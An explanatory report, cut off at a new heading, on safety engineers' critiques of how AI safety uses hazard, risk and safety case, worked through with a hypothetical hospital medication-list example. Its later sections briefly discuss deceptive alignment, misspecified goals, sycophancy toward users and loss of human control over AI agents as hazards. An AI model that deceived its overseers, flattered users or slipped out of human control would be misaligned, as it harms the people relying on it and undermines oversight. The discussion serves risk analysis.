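# Safety engineers' critiques of how AI safety uses hazard, risk and safety case

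## What do safety engineers mean by hazard, risk and safety case?

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping technical systems such as aircraft, reactors, railways and medical devices from killing or injuring people, or from seriously damaging property and the environment. AI safety is a younger field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. Much of its work is on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Over the past few years, AI safety researchers and the companies that build these models have adopted several safety engineering terms, including hazard, risk and safety case. A number of safety engineers object that they adopted the terms without the procedures that give them their meaning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) warned that the borrowed terms suggest a rigour that may be missing, and so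 can give people who rely on an AI system a false sense of safety.

The main critics come from different traditions within safety engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, has a background in assuring safety-critical software and argues largely from that field's standards. Roel Dobbe, at Delft University of Technology, works in the system safety tradition of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, which attributes accidents more to interactions between parts, people and organisations than to broken components. A group at the University of York specialises in how to build and present a safety argument, and one at City St George's, University of London, in how much confidence such an argument deserves. These critics use mostly the same terms but define some of them differently.

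These terms follow the order of a project, which engineers call the safety life cycle. Its best-known version has 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning, and comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. The commission published the standard in 1998 and revised it in 2010; the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third edition. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text, describes the worry about software that led to the standard. Before the 1980s, protective systems ran on simple relays, which engineers could understand and verify. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals doubted that anyone should trust them with protection, because software was harder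 to understand and a fault in it could stay hidden for years until a rare condition triggered it. The standard grew out of the industry's efforts to use these controllers safely, and the functional safety standards for cars, railways and process plants build on it.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a general-purpose language model to draft medication lists for patients going home. A doctor reads and signs each draft before the patient leaves.

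### The system, its harms and its hazards

Engineers begin by defining the system's boundary and purpose. They leave out protective devices at this stage because they first want to know how dangerous the equipment is without them. Lundteigen cautions against drawing the boundary too narrowly, since an analyst who studies a ship's propeller apart from its engine will miss how the two interact. In the hospital, a boundary around the language model alone is probably too narrow. A more useful one also includes the doctor who signs and the record system that supplies the patient's notes. Engineers also describe the conditions of use, such as which wards and which patients (for automated vehicles, they call this the operational design domain).

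Then they list the harms, the outcomes to avoid. In the hospital, a patient might bleed to death on a doubled dose of a blood thinner, or have a stroke because the medication list left the drug out. Engineers have mostly counted physical and environmental harm, though *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that they increasingly count some psychological harm.

In the tradition of IEC 61508, a hazard is a potential source of harm, while Leveson's school uses the word for a dangerous state of the system. Lundteigen explains the IEC 61508 usage with a washing machine. The rotating drum and the water are hazards, but they hurt nobody while the door stays shut. The hazardous event is the door opening in mid-cycle, which may lead to a wet floor or crushed fingers, depending on where someone puts a hand. In the hospital, the hazard would be the blood thinner itself,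 and the hazardous event would be a patient going home with a list that gives the wrong dose. The initiating event is the fault that starts this off, such as a draft that repeats the dose from an earlier admission.

Engineers find hazards through hazard analysis, a systematic procedure that leaves a record of what the analysts examined. One of the oldest methods is the Hazard and Operability Study, or HAZOP, which began in process plants. People who design, run and maintain the plant meet in a workshop and go through it section by section. For each section they combine a property, such as pressure or flow, with a guideword, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" or "other than". For "more pressure" in a tank, they ask what could raise the pressure, and might find that an outlet valve can close by mistake and cause an explosion. They record the cause, the consequence, the existing protection,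 how often the event might happen, how bad it would be, what further action to take, and who must take it.

Analysts have also used HAZOP on data flows, program logic and work processes, so the hospital could try it. Applied to an entry on the list, "no" gives a missing drug, "more" gives an overdose, "as well as" gives a drug that doctors stopped during the stay but that reappears beside its replacement, and "other than" gives a different drug with a similar name. HAZOP records the combinations in a table where a colleague can see which ones nobody considered, whereas a clever tester might think of all four errors in an afternoon but would leave no such record.

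### How much risk, and how much is tolerable

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Lundteigen takes the idea from three questions that Kaplan and Garrick posed in 1981: what could go wrong, how often does it happen, and what are the consequences? For each hazardous event *i* this becomes

Risk*ᵢ* = F*ᵢ* × C*ᵢ*

where F is the frequency or probability of the event and C is the range of its possible consequences, since one event can end in several ways. Where no one has reliable figures, analysts score both on a scale, often from one to five, and plot the events in a matrix. More recent definitions, such as the one in the risk management standard ISO 31000, also put weight on how much the analysts actually know. A frequency that comes from thirty years of valve records and a frequency that comes from three people's opinion can look identical in the matrix.

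To judge from the estimate whether the system is safe enough, somebody has to set a tolerable risk, which IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines as the risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The inputs it lists include the law, guidance from the regulator, industry standards, independent scientific advice and agreements between the parties involved, and it calls the views of the people exposed to the danger important. The limit is usually lower for the public than for employees, and accidents that kill many people at once often have a separate, stricter limit.

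Offshore oil and gas operators, for instance, often set a limit of once in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function, such as the supporting structure or the escape routes. They typically set a limit ten times lower for any single event that could cause such a loss. Lundteigen concedes that these thresholds are hard to set because whoever sets one indirectly accepts that some people will die, though rarely.

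British practice replaces the single threshold with three regions. In the top region, the risk is unacceptable and the operator must reduce it. In the bottom region, the risk is broadly acceptable, often because it is well below the risks of ordinary life, and nobody expects further work. In the middle region, the operator may run the system only after reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth. A measure that costs only somewhat more than its benefit is still required, and the closer the risk is to the unacceptable region, the more the operator must be willing to spend. Deciding when a cost becomes gross takes judgement, and engineers argue about it.

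### From a tolerable rate to a safety requirement

The distance between the risk as it stands and the risk people will tolerate determines how good the protection has to be. Suppose that a fault in the controls of a chemical tank will push the pressure past its limit 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that without protection the tank then explodes. Suppose also that the tolerable rate for the explosion is 2 in 100,000 a year. Both figures are made up for illustration, but the method is standard. Dividing the first by the second gives the risk reduction factor:

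0.1 ÷ 0.00002 = 5,000

Protection must therefore stop all but one in 5,000 of the dangerous episodes. If a shutdown function is the only protection, its probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when needed) can be at most 0.0002, or 0.02%.

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the levels as percentages and risk reduction factors, and Lundteigen adds the hourly rates that apply to functions in frequent or constant use.

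| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The tank's shutdown function, at 0.02%, falls in SIL 3. The designers could meet that figure with two devices instead of one, by pairing an electronic shutdown that fails 1% of the time with a mechanical relief valve that fails 2% of the time, because 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The electronic shutdown would then be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, where Lundteigen takes the stricter level. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two devices fail independently. If one blocked pipe can disable both, the true probability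 that both fail may be far higher than 0.02%.

The percentages apply to functions that are needed less than about once a year. A dose check that ran on every draft in the hospital would be needed many times a day, so its target would come from the hourly column. At SIL 3, that target allows one dangerous failure in about 1,100 to 11,000 years of running. Some industries regard SIL 4 as unrealistic and exclude it, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

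The result is a set of safety requirements, which engineers keep separate from ordinary requirements. An ordinary requirement describes what users want from the system, such as "the draft shall include every current prescription." A safety requirement comes from the hazard analysis and limits the harm the system can do, even when it works as designed. In the hospital, a safety requirement might be that if a dose exceeds the maximum in the hospital's drug reference, the software shall withhold the list until a pharmacist confirms it. For an industrial plant, the specification must also define each function's safe state, how quickly the function must reach that state, and how often staff must test the function.

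### Parts that wear out and designs that are wrong

The arithmetic above suits physical parts such as valves and circuits. Valves corrode and stick, radiation damages circuits, and engineers can measure how often these breakdowns happen across thousands of identical parts. They call this random hardware failure, and a spare is a good remedy for it. If one pressure sensor fails, a second of the same type will probably still work.

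A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, installation or use of a system. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, a programming error in which two threads of a program access the same data at the same moment and corrupt it. The fault has been in the code since it was written, every copy has it, and it will cause a failure whenever the timing is right. Removing it requires a change to the design. Software has no material to wear out, so all of its own failures are systematic, though the machine it runs on can still break at random. The commission remarks that redundant channels of identical hardware, which work well against random failure, "are of little use in reducing systematic failures such as software errors".

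The commission accepts that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified, though it allows that an average rate can sometimes be estimated. As a substitute for measuring a figure like 0.02% in software, it sets out methods of work that become stricter as the level rises. They cover documentation, the division of a program into small modules, testing, and the choice of programming language, where developers should avoid features that are hard to verify, such as recursion. A developer who has met all the requirements may claim to have met the numerical target too. A SIL for software therefore mainly reflects the care taken in developing it, and its number is much weaker evidence than the same number for a valve with a long service record. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs, but they still think that equivalent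 standards for frontier AI could be useful.

The compromise works even less well for language models. A model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same patient's notes may produce a correct list on one run and a wrong one on the next. The tendency to go wrong on certain kinds of notes comes from training, and every copy of the model has it, even though the errors look like random failures. A second copy set to check the first would probably miss many of the same errors. Khlaaf also points out that many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in conventional software do not carry over. They depend on a program's design determining what it does, whereas a machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

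### The argument, and the years after it

Engineers put the results together and defend them in a safety case. The usual definition, from a 2007 British defence standard, is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Safety cases have been part of British regulation since the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that a safety case is meant to show that the system meets a threshold people have already derived from an analysis of risk, not to produce that threshold.

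The top claim in the hospital's safety case might be that the drafting system is acceptably safe for adults leaving two named wards, provided that a doctor reviews every draft. The next level would have one claim for each hazardous event, for example that the arrangements make wrong doses of blood thinners sufficiently rare. The evidence would sit below these claims and might include tests of the dose check and a trial in which the hospital planted errors in drafts and counted how many the doctors caught. Many engineers draw such arguments as diagrams, often in Goal Structuring Notation, which puts goals at the top and references to test results and data at the bottom. The links between claims and evidence need as much attention as the evidence itself. The trial with planted errors supports the claim only if doctors read as carefully in everyday work as they did during the trial, and a reader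 of the safety case should be able to find and challenge that assumption.

Two records support the argument. The hazard log lists every known hazard and what the team is doing about it. The residual risk documentation describes the risk that remains after all the measures, and a named risk owner must decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In the process industry, an independent assessor, often from another company, must also review the safety functions before start-up, spot-checking documents such as the hazard analysis and the training records. Further reviews follow during operation, for example every five years.

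Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case starts with development and ends with decommissioning. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, not because the test flights ended without a crash. The work continues after release. Lundteigen describes plant owners who keep it up for 10 to 30 years, recording each failure, recalculating the failure probabilities from what has happened, and testing more often or replacing equipment when a safety function falls short of its required level. While a safety function is out of service, something else has to take its place.

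Any modification sends the project back to whichever earlier phase it affects. For the hospital, this would apply when the supplier replaces the language model with a newer version, even if nothing on the doctor's screen looks different. A single software upgrade can also invalidate evidence from past use. The certification company Exida suggests 30 million operating hours, across at least ten different applications, before treating a device as proven in use, which takes about 3.4 years with 1,000 devices in service.

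## Which risk concepts did AI safety borrow, and how did it define them?

Safety engineering terms reached machine learning research largely through two papers by Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and several co-authors. They wrote both papers to help researchers choose problems to work on, and neither paper assessed a particular system.

### A defence review and a wet floor

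*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into four areas. Robustness research helps models withstand attacks and unusual events, and monitoring research develops ways to detect misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment research is meant to produce models that pursue what people value. Systemic safety covers a model's surroundings, such as the security of the computers that hold it.

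The paper's risk terms are in an appendix. Its four dimensions of risk come from the US Department of Defense's 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a planning document for the armed forces. The paper replaces the department's category for managing personnel with the risk that a single machine learning system works unreliably. It keeps the risk that an organisation operates its systems unsafely, the risk that institutions and society handle them badly, and a category for future versions of all these problems. A table marks which of twelve research problems reduces which risk, and all twelve are marked under future risks.

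A footnote in the paper defines hazards as factors with the potential to cause harm, and risk as a hazard's prevalence multiplied by the amount of exposure to it and by how much damage it does. The example is a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor lowers the risk, which the paper classes as systemic safety. A warning sign that people heed reduces their exposure, which corresponds to monitoring. Young adults are less fragile than elderly people, which corresponds to robustness. Alignment has no counterpart in the example, but the paper adds that it makes systems inherently less hazardous.

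A second table lists five "abstract hazards": known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence (dangers that appear only as a system grows or its parts combine), long tails (rare and extreme events), and adversaries and deception. An engineer would struggle to use most of these. For example, a HAZOP team can trace the causes of "more pressure" but not of "unknown unknowns". They make more sense as headings for a research programme, since a researcher can work on detecting unfamiliar inputs without knowing which ones will appear.

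### The risk equation

A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, set out the vocabulary in full. Their subject was existential risk, or x-risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm", which is close to the usage of IEC 61508. For this definition they cite a US emergency management glossary and Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, although Leveson uses the word for a dangerous state of the system. Their equation is:

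Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here covers both how severe and how common a danger is. Leaks from a chemical plant illustrate the terms, and each term is matched to an area of AI research.

| Term | How to reduce it at a chemical plant | Matching research area |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Use less dangerous chemicals | Alignment |
| Exposure | Build the plant far from where people live | Monitoring |
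| Vulnerability | Give workers protective clothing | Robustness |

Systemic safety acts on all three terms.

Other fields use similar equations. *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) contrasts technical safety, which multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity, with security, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and severity. Environmental risk assessment uses exposure and impact. Threat and vulnerability in the security formula together correspond roughly to probability in the safety formula, so using three factors is not an error.

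An engineer can calculate very little with this version. The figures for the chemical tank led to a target for its shutdown function, but Hendrycks and Mazeika call their equation "notional" and explain that "×" "merely indicates interaction", so it has no units and gives no figure to compare with a limit. They add that one can combine hazards into an expected risk by weighting them by their probabilities, but they give no method for finding those probabilities.

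They don't keep to this caveat. They extend the equation by dividing by the ability to cope, and reason that this ability might be zero if people lost control of a powerful AI system. Since existential catastrophes are permanent, they conclude that the risk of them is "limitlessly great". To reach that conclusion, they have to treat the symbols as arithmetic, in which division by zero is undefined. An infinite risk also doesn't help anyone set priorities, because it stays infinite when the hazard is halved.

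A different problem with matching the terms to research areas is that the vulnerable party changes. In the wet floor example it is the person who slips, but in robustness research it is the model, because a strange input can cause it to make errors. If the hospital's supplier trains its language model to cope with badly scanned notes, doubled doses of blood thinner become rarer, which in the equation is a reduction in the hazard. Patients are still just as vulnerable to a doubled dose. A blood test a few days after discharge would make them less vulnerable without any change to the model.

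### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika also adopted a measure that the mathematician Terence Tao had proposed in 2021. If an event succeeds with probability *p*, its number of "nines" is:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% has one nine and 99.99% has four, so each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. The safety integrity levels for rarely needed functions use the same scale, since each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates. The tank's shutdown function, which is allowed to fail on 0.02% of demands, has 3.7 nines.

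The number of nines describes a system's reliability per use, so the number of failures also depends on how often people use it. At 99.99%, a system used 10,000 times a year fails about once a year. In a billion uses, it fails about 100,000 times. It would need nine nines (99.9999999%) to bring that expected number down to one.

Someone also has to specify what counts as success. Suppose the hospital checks 100,000 drafts and finds 100 with errors, including ten that could have seriously hurt a patient. The system has three nines (99.9%) if success means a draft with no errors, but four (99.99%) if it means a draft with no dangerous errors.

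The range of uses matters just as much. Suppose 99% of the drafts are for routine patients, with a success rate of 99.99%, and 1% are for transplant patients, whose complicated prescriptions bring the rate down to 99%. The overall failure rate is then:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199

That is 3.7 nines, the same as the tank's shutdown function. But a transplant centre that installs the same software gets two nines, with the model unchanged. The designers of the shutdown function know what it must do and under what conditions before they calculate anything. People ask a general-purpose model for whatever they like, so a reliability figure means little without a statement of which requests it covers and in what proportions.

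Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the measure to civilisation as a whole, where success means that humanity survives. If existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, which they admit is a simplification, one more nine makes humanity's expected lifetime ten times longer. They don't show how to get from a model's success rate on its tasks to the probability that humanity survives. They accept that many ordinary risks become acceptable once reliability is high enough, but argue that nobody can tolerate a permanent catastrophe even once, so the nines should keep rising. This is a defensible moral position on extinction, but it gives designers no target for how much protection is enough.

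### What the papers took and what they left behind

Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves complained that their own field's writing on existential risk tended to rely on "inchoate hazard analysis". They had read the systems literature, and they adapted one of Leveson's control-structure diagrams, which map the people and organisations that control a system. They also warned against looking for a root cause. Older methods, they wrote, assume that one fault sets off a chain of events, whereas failures in complex systems arise from feedback loops and many contributing factors, including safety culture, alarm fatigue and commercial pressure. Leveson's school would agree with nearly all of this.

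They used the diagram differently, though, to argue that nobody should demand a direct link between every piece of safety research and some specific failure, because indirect causes matter too. In Leveson's method, STPA, the analyst goes through the control actions on the diagram and asks when each would be unsafe.

AI safety researchers also borrowed design principles, including redundancy, layered defences (defence in depth), fail-safes, and giving each agent only the permissions it needs. Most of these carry over well. Redundancy is an exception because they describe it as using similar components to remove single points of failure, and similar language models are likely to share faults.

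The paper did not import a procedure that starts from the losses to avoid and ends in testable requirements. The nearest thing in it is the X-Risk Sheet, a form with 15 questions that researchers fill in about a research paper. The questions cover which hazards the work reduces, whether the results rest on strong assumptions, and whether the method might also make AI more capable. A funder could use the form to compare projects, but it begins with a technique and looks for risks that the technique might reduce. The paper's running example also begins with a technique, anomaly detection, which means software that flags unusual inputs or behaviour. The paper repeatedly shows how this technique helps with the concepts it has just introduced. An analyst who began with a patient bleeding to death might find that the worst weakness was a records system that sometimes omits the patient's weight.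 Starting from a list of research areas would not lead them to that weakness.

Their eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" are similarly loose. Enfeeblement, in which people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer govern themselves, is a harm. Proxy misspecification, in which a system pursues a flawed stand-in for what people want, is a design fault. Weaponisation is something people do with a system. A hazard analysis would try to connect these as causes and consequences, but here they are listed side by side.

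Hendrycks and colleagues justified leaving safety engineering's methods behind by arguing that methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, and that software methods would probably not carry over to machine learning. Learned weights are inscrutable, a model has no separate modules to examine, and tests on individual cases reveal little about untested ones.

But the argument is stronger for verifying code than for the early phases of the life cycle, because nobody needs to read a model's weights to list the harms, draw the system boundary or ask who will check the output. The history is also less clear-cut than the authors suggest. For the hardware methods they cite a handbook on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which asks how each component can fail and with what effect, but HAZOP, another hardware method, did carry over to program logic. Both papers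 also cite a 1984 estimate from aircraft procurement that about 75% of the decisions critical to safety come early in development, which is a good reason to do a hazard analysis then.

### From research agenda to international report

The vocabulary then reached governments. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the participating countries backed an international scientific report chaired by the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Mazeika joined the writing group for the first full edition, and John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, was a senior adviser. That edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), defines risk much as engineers do. It defines a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm", which is nearer to what IEC 61508 would call a hazardous event.

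The Bengio report covers far more of safety engineering than the earlier papers. It recommends a "system safety" approach and explains that accidents can have more complex causes than the failure of a component. It also mentions ALARP, the numerical risk limits that nuclear regulators set, and safety cases. Its suggestions for applying these ideas to AI are less developed. Safety analysis traces how the failure of a part can endanger the whole, and the report suggests applying it by studying how the security of the training data affects the security of the model. In the hospital, such a study would leave out the doctor and the patient.

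By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Several leading developers referred to safety cases, but few used them, and experts disagreed about whether they suit general-purpose AI. Developers often implied their risk thresholds through the precautions they chose instead of stating them. The update also recommended layered safeguards, but acknowledged that a skilled attacker can design an attack to break each layer in turn. The layers then do not fail independently, which is a requirement for the tank's two protective devices.

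The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), improved the entry on safety analysis, which in 2025 had covered only component failures. The new entry adds interactions between subsystems, human factors and the environment, and lists STPA as a method that researchers have applied to AI. Dobbe, who had published a response to the first edition, and Hendrycks were informal reviewers.

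Bengio and colleagues list system safety analysis in an alphabetical table of 14 methods, alongside benchmarks, red teaming and risk matrices. The table presents the methods as separate options, although in the safety life cycle such methods build on one another, and they note that not all of them will suit every developer. They define risk tolerance as the level of risk an organisation is willing to accept, whereas IEC ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. Bengio and colleagues also report that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

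## Is a hazard a source of harm or a state of the system?

Hendrycks and Mazeika defined a hazard as a source of danger and cited Leveson, who defines the word differently. The US military and flood planners use other definitions. The choice of definition matters because an analyst can turn some kinds of hazard directly into a safety requirement, while others only identify a general concern.

### Four definitions

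The "source" definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, which engineers usually call Guide 51. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", as IEC 61508 does, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The entry *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, gives the same definition of a hazard and allows people to name one after either its origin or the harm they expect, as in "drowning hazard".

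The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a failed mission or a leak of private data.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) comes close to this. It defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" that kills people, makes them ill, or damages property or the environment. It uses separate terms for the mechanism that triggers a hazard (causal factor) and for a substance that is dangerous by nature (hazardous material). The word "unplanned" fits accidents better than attacks, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a poisoning is planning the harm.

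Disaster planners use "hazard" for things like floods, epidemics and factory explosions. *Definition*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may kill people, damage property or disrupt society. It treats probability as a property of the hazard, along with location, intensity and frequency, whereas engineers count probability as part of the risk. Planners cannot change how often earthquakes happen, so they work on where people live and how strong their houses are. The hazard term in Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk equation resembles this usage because it also includes frequency, but an AI developer, unlike a planner facing an earthquake, can also change the hazard itself.

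Applied to the hospital, the three engineering definitions give different names to the same things.

| In the hospital | ISO/IEC | Department of Defense | Leveson and Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blood thinner | Hazard | Hazardous material | No special term |
| A draft repeats an old dose | No special term | Causal factor | Cause of a hazard |
| The patient leaves with the wrong dose on the list | Hazardous event | Hazard | Hazard |
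| The patient bleeds to death | Harm | Mishap | Loss |

Two engineers could agree on every fact about this accident and still disagree about which row contains the hazard.

Usage in practice is less consistent than the table. The medical device standard, ISO 14971, uses the "source" definition, but its examples of hazards include incorrect information, such as a wrong manual or display. The Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, notes that these examples often confuse people, because information cannot injure anyone directly and is only one link in a chain of causes. The wrong list is a hazard going by the standard's examples, but on the consultancy's reading it is a cause and the drug is the hazard.

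The occupational safety standard ISO 45001 also defines a hazard as a source, but a note to the definition includes hazardous situations and circumstances. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces the note in ERA's *Hazard*. IADC's *Hazard*, from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, gives offshore drillers several definitions. One defines a hazard as a property of an agent, another as an object, physical effect or condition, and a third as a situation or event.

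### From a hazard to a requirement

Treating a hazard as a state has the advantage of keeping it inside the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing that boundary around the parts of the system that its designers can at least partly control. At a nuclear plant, deaths may depend on a release of radioactive material, the distance to the nearest city and the wind. The engineers can't control the wind, so they treat the release as the hazard, even if it hurts nobody. Similarly, a family doctor might notice a doubled dose before the patient takes it, but the hospital should not rely on that.

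They also describe some common mistakes. One is to call "aircraft in flight" a hazard. Flight could end in a crash, but an aircraft has to fly to do its job. Another is to list "brake failure", which is a possible cause of a hazard. An analyst who starts from the brakes may overlook other ways for a vehicle to get too close to an obstacle. A third is to use the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because the description is supposed to specify what unsafe means.

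When a hazard is stated in this form, the analyst inverts it to get a requirement. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a constraint that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. A further constraint is that if two aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and prevent a collision. Neither constraint prescribes a particular device, so the designers can look for the best one.

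Here are three hazards from the hospital, each worded both ways.

| Hazard as a source | Requirement | Hazard as a state | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners | Where possible, prescribe a drug that leaves more room for dosing errors | A patient leaves with a list that gives a different dose from the current prescription | Every dose on a list that leaves with a patient must match the current prescription |
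| Hallucination (the model's tendency to make things up) | None that anyone could test | A patient leaves with a list that includes a drug no doctor prescribed | Every drug on a list that leaves with a patient must have a current prescription |
| Confidential patient data | Remove names and addresses before the notes reach the model | Someone with no part in the patient's care can read the list | Only people involved in the patient's care may have access to the list |

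Staff could test the requirements in the last column, for example by comparing a month's lists with the prescriptions. Each state also suggests a second requirement for when the first one fails. If a patient has gone home with the wrong dose, the hospital must find out and reach the patient in time.

Defining the hazardous state still takes care. If the doctor prescribed the wrong dose, following a list that matches the prescription can kill the patient. The analyst has to decide whether the prescribing decision is inside the system boundary. If it is, the first hazard has to be worded more broadly.

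Two of the three "source" wordings lead to a useful requirement, because the hospital can remove the source or replace it with something milder. ISO/IEC ranks these measures above guards and warnings because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. An analyst who thought only about the list leaving the ward might never ask whether the patient could take a different drug.

"Hallucination" is much less useful to the hospital, because a requirement to reduce it would still need to specify by how much and in which parts of the draft. The term covers both an invented middle initial and an invented drug, but not a doubled dose that the model copies faithfully from an earlier admission, which may kill the patient. "Deception", "bias" and "bioweapons knowledge" have the same weakness. They name a tendency or an ability that a model may have every day, without specifying when the system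 has become dangerous.

Engineers write such lists too. *AI Hazard Management*, by Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich (2023), starts from the definition in Guide 51, then uses "AI hazard" for the root causes that stop an AI system from doing its intended job. For example, it cites the finding that standard detection models recognise light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones, and gives biased training data as a possible hazard behind this. In Leveson's terms, biased data would be a cause, and the hazard would be a car that gets too close to a pedestrian. The list is still useful in practice because it sorts each problem by the stage of development where it arises and by who should deal with it.

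They also explain why they couldn't simply adopt the car industry's definition. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, counts a source of harm as a hazard only if it comes from a malfunction. A pedestrian detector may behave exactly as trained and still miss someone, and the industry had to add another standard for vehicles that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation.

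Hazards can be defined as system states for an AI developer as well as for a hospital ward. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic company that uses AI agents to write its own code, and they treated the whole company as the system. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's capabilities or autonomy. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the safeguards must match or exceed both at all times. This constraint is harder to test than the hospital's because someone must first measure the model's capabilities, but the company can use it to recognise when it is in a hazardous state.

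### When does a misspecified goal become a hazard?

Feakins and colleagues, the York group, take it as well established that goal misspecification, in which a system pursues a goal that differs from what its designers wanted, is a hazard. But in a 2024 paper on AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors consider only catastrophes, which they define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it causes that much harm, or whether it is enough that people could foresee a certain number of deaths. They also ask whether the system has to be superintelligent and scheming as well. They ask who decides, and suggest that this is where risk management should come in.

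Under both definitions, a damage threshold doesn't decide what counts as a hazard. Suppose the hospital's supplier trained its model to write draft lists that doctors sign without changes, when the hospital wanted accurate ones. For most patients the two goals produce the same list, but now and then the model will write something that looks familiar and is wrong, and a hurried doctor will sign it. Under Guide 51, the misspecified goal was a potential source of harm from the start, whether it goes on to hurt one patient or a thousand, though the number of patients affects the risk. For Leveson's school, the goal is never a hazard, because it is a cause, like the failed brake. The hazard is the patient leaving with the wrong list. In both cases, the threshold only limits which harms the analysis covers.

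Who sets that limit remains open. Leveson and Thomas leave the choice of losses to the stakeholders, and say management, regulators or customers may make it. They also tell analysts to record any loss they deliberately leave out. An analysis that covers only catastrophes would leave out most of the harm from sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Feakins and colleagues mention sycophancy as a possible cause of psychological harm. A developer may have good reasons to limit an analysis this way, but sycophancy could still harm users.

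Part of the puzzle comes from how Feakins and colleagues ask when a hazard becomes a hazardous event, as if an event were a hazard that had grown large enough. In Guide 51, which they quote, an event is something that happens. Yet their example safety case treats deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals, as a hazardous event. It does the same with the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model can have that ability without anything happening, whereas somebody obtaining working instructions for a nerve agent would be an event. In the same paper, Feakins and colleagues insist that people must define hazards clearly and use the term consistently.

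Writers also differ on whether "loss of control" is a harm or a hazardous state. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) report that some writers treat it as a harm in its own right, because losing control of an AI system is psychologically damaging whatever happens next. They say the more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Carlucci and colleagues treat it as both. They define it as a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time, but they also list losing control of the company's infrastructure as a loss. Leveson's method allows loss of control to count as a loss, since stakeholders may value control for its own sake. The analyst then has to find hazards that come before it, such as the mismatched safeguards, because otherwise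 the hazard and the loss would be the same.

### The hazard categories of a benchmark

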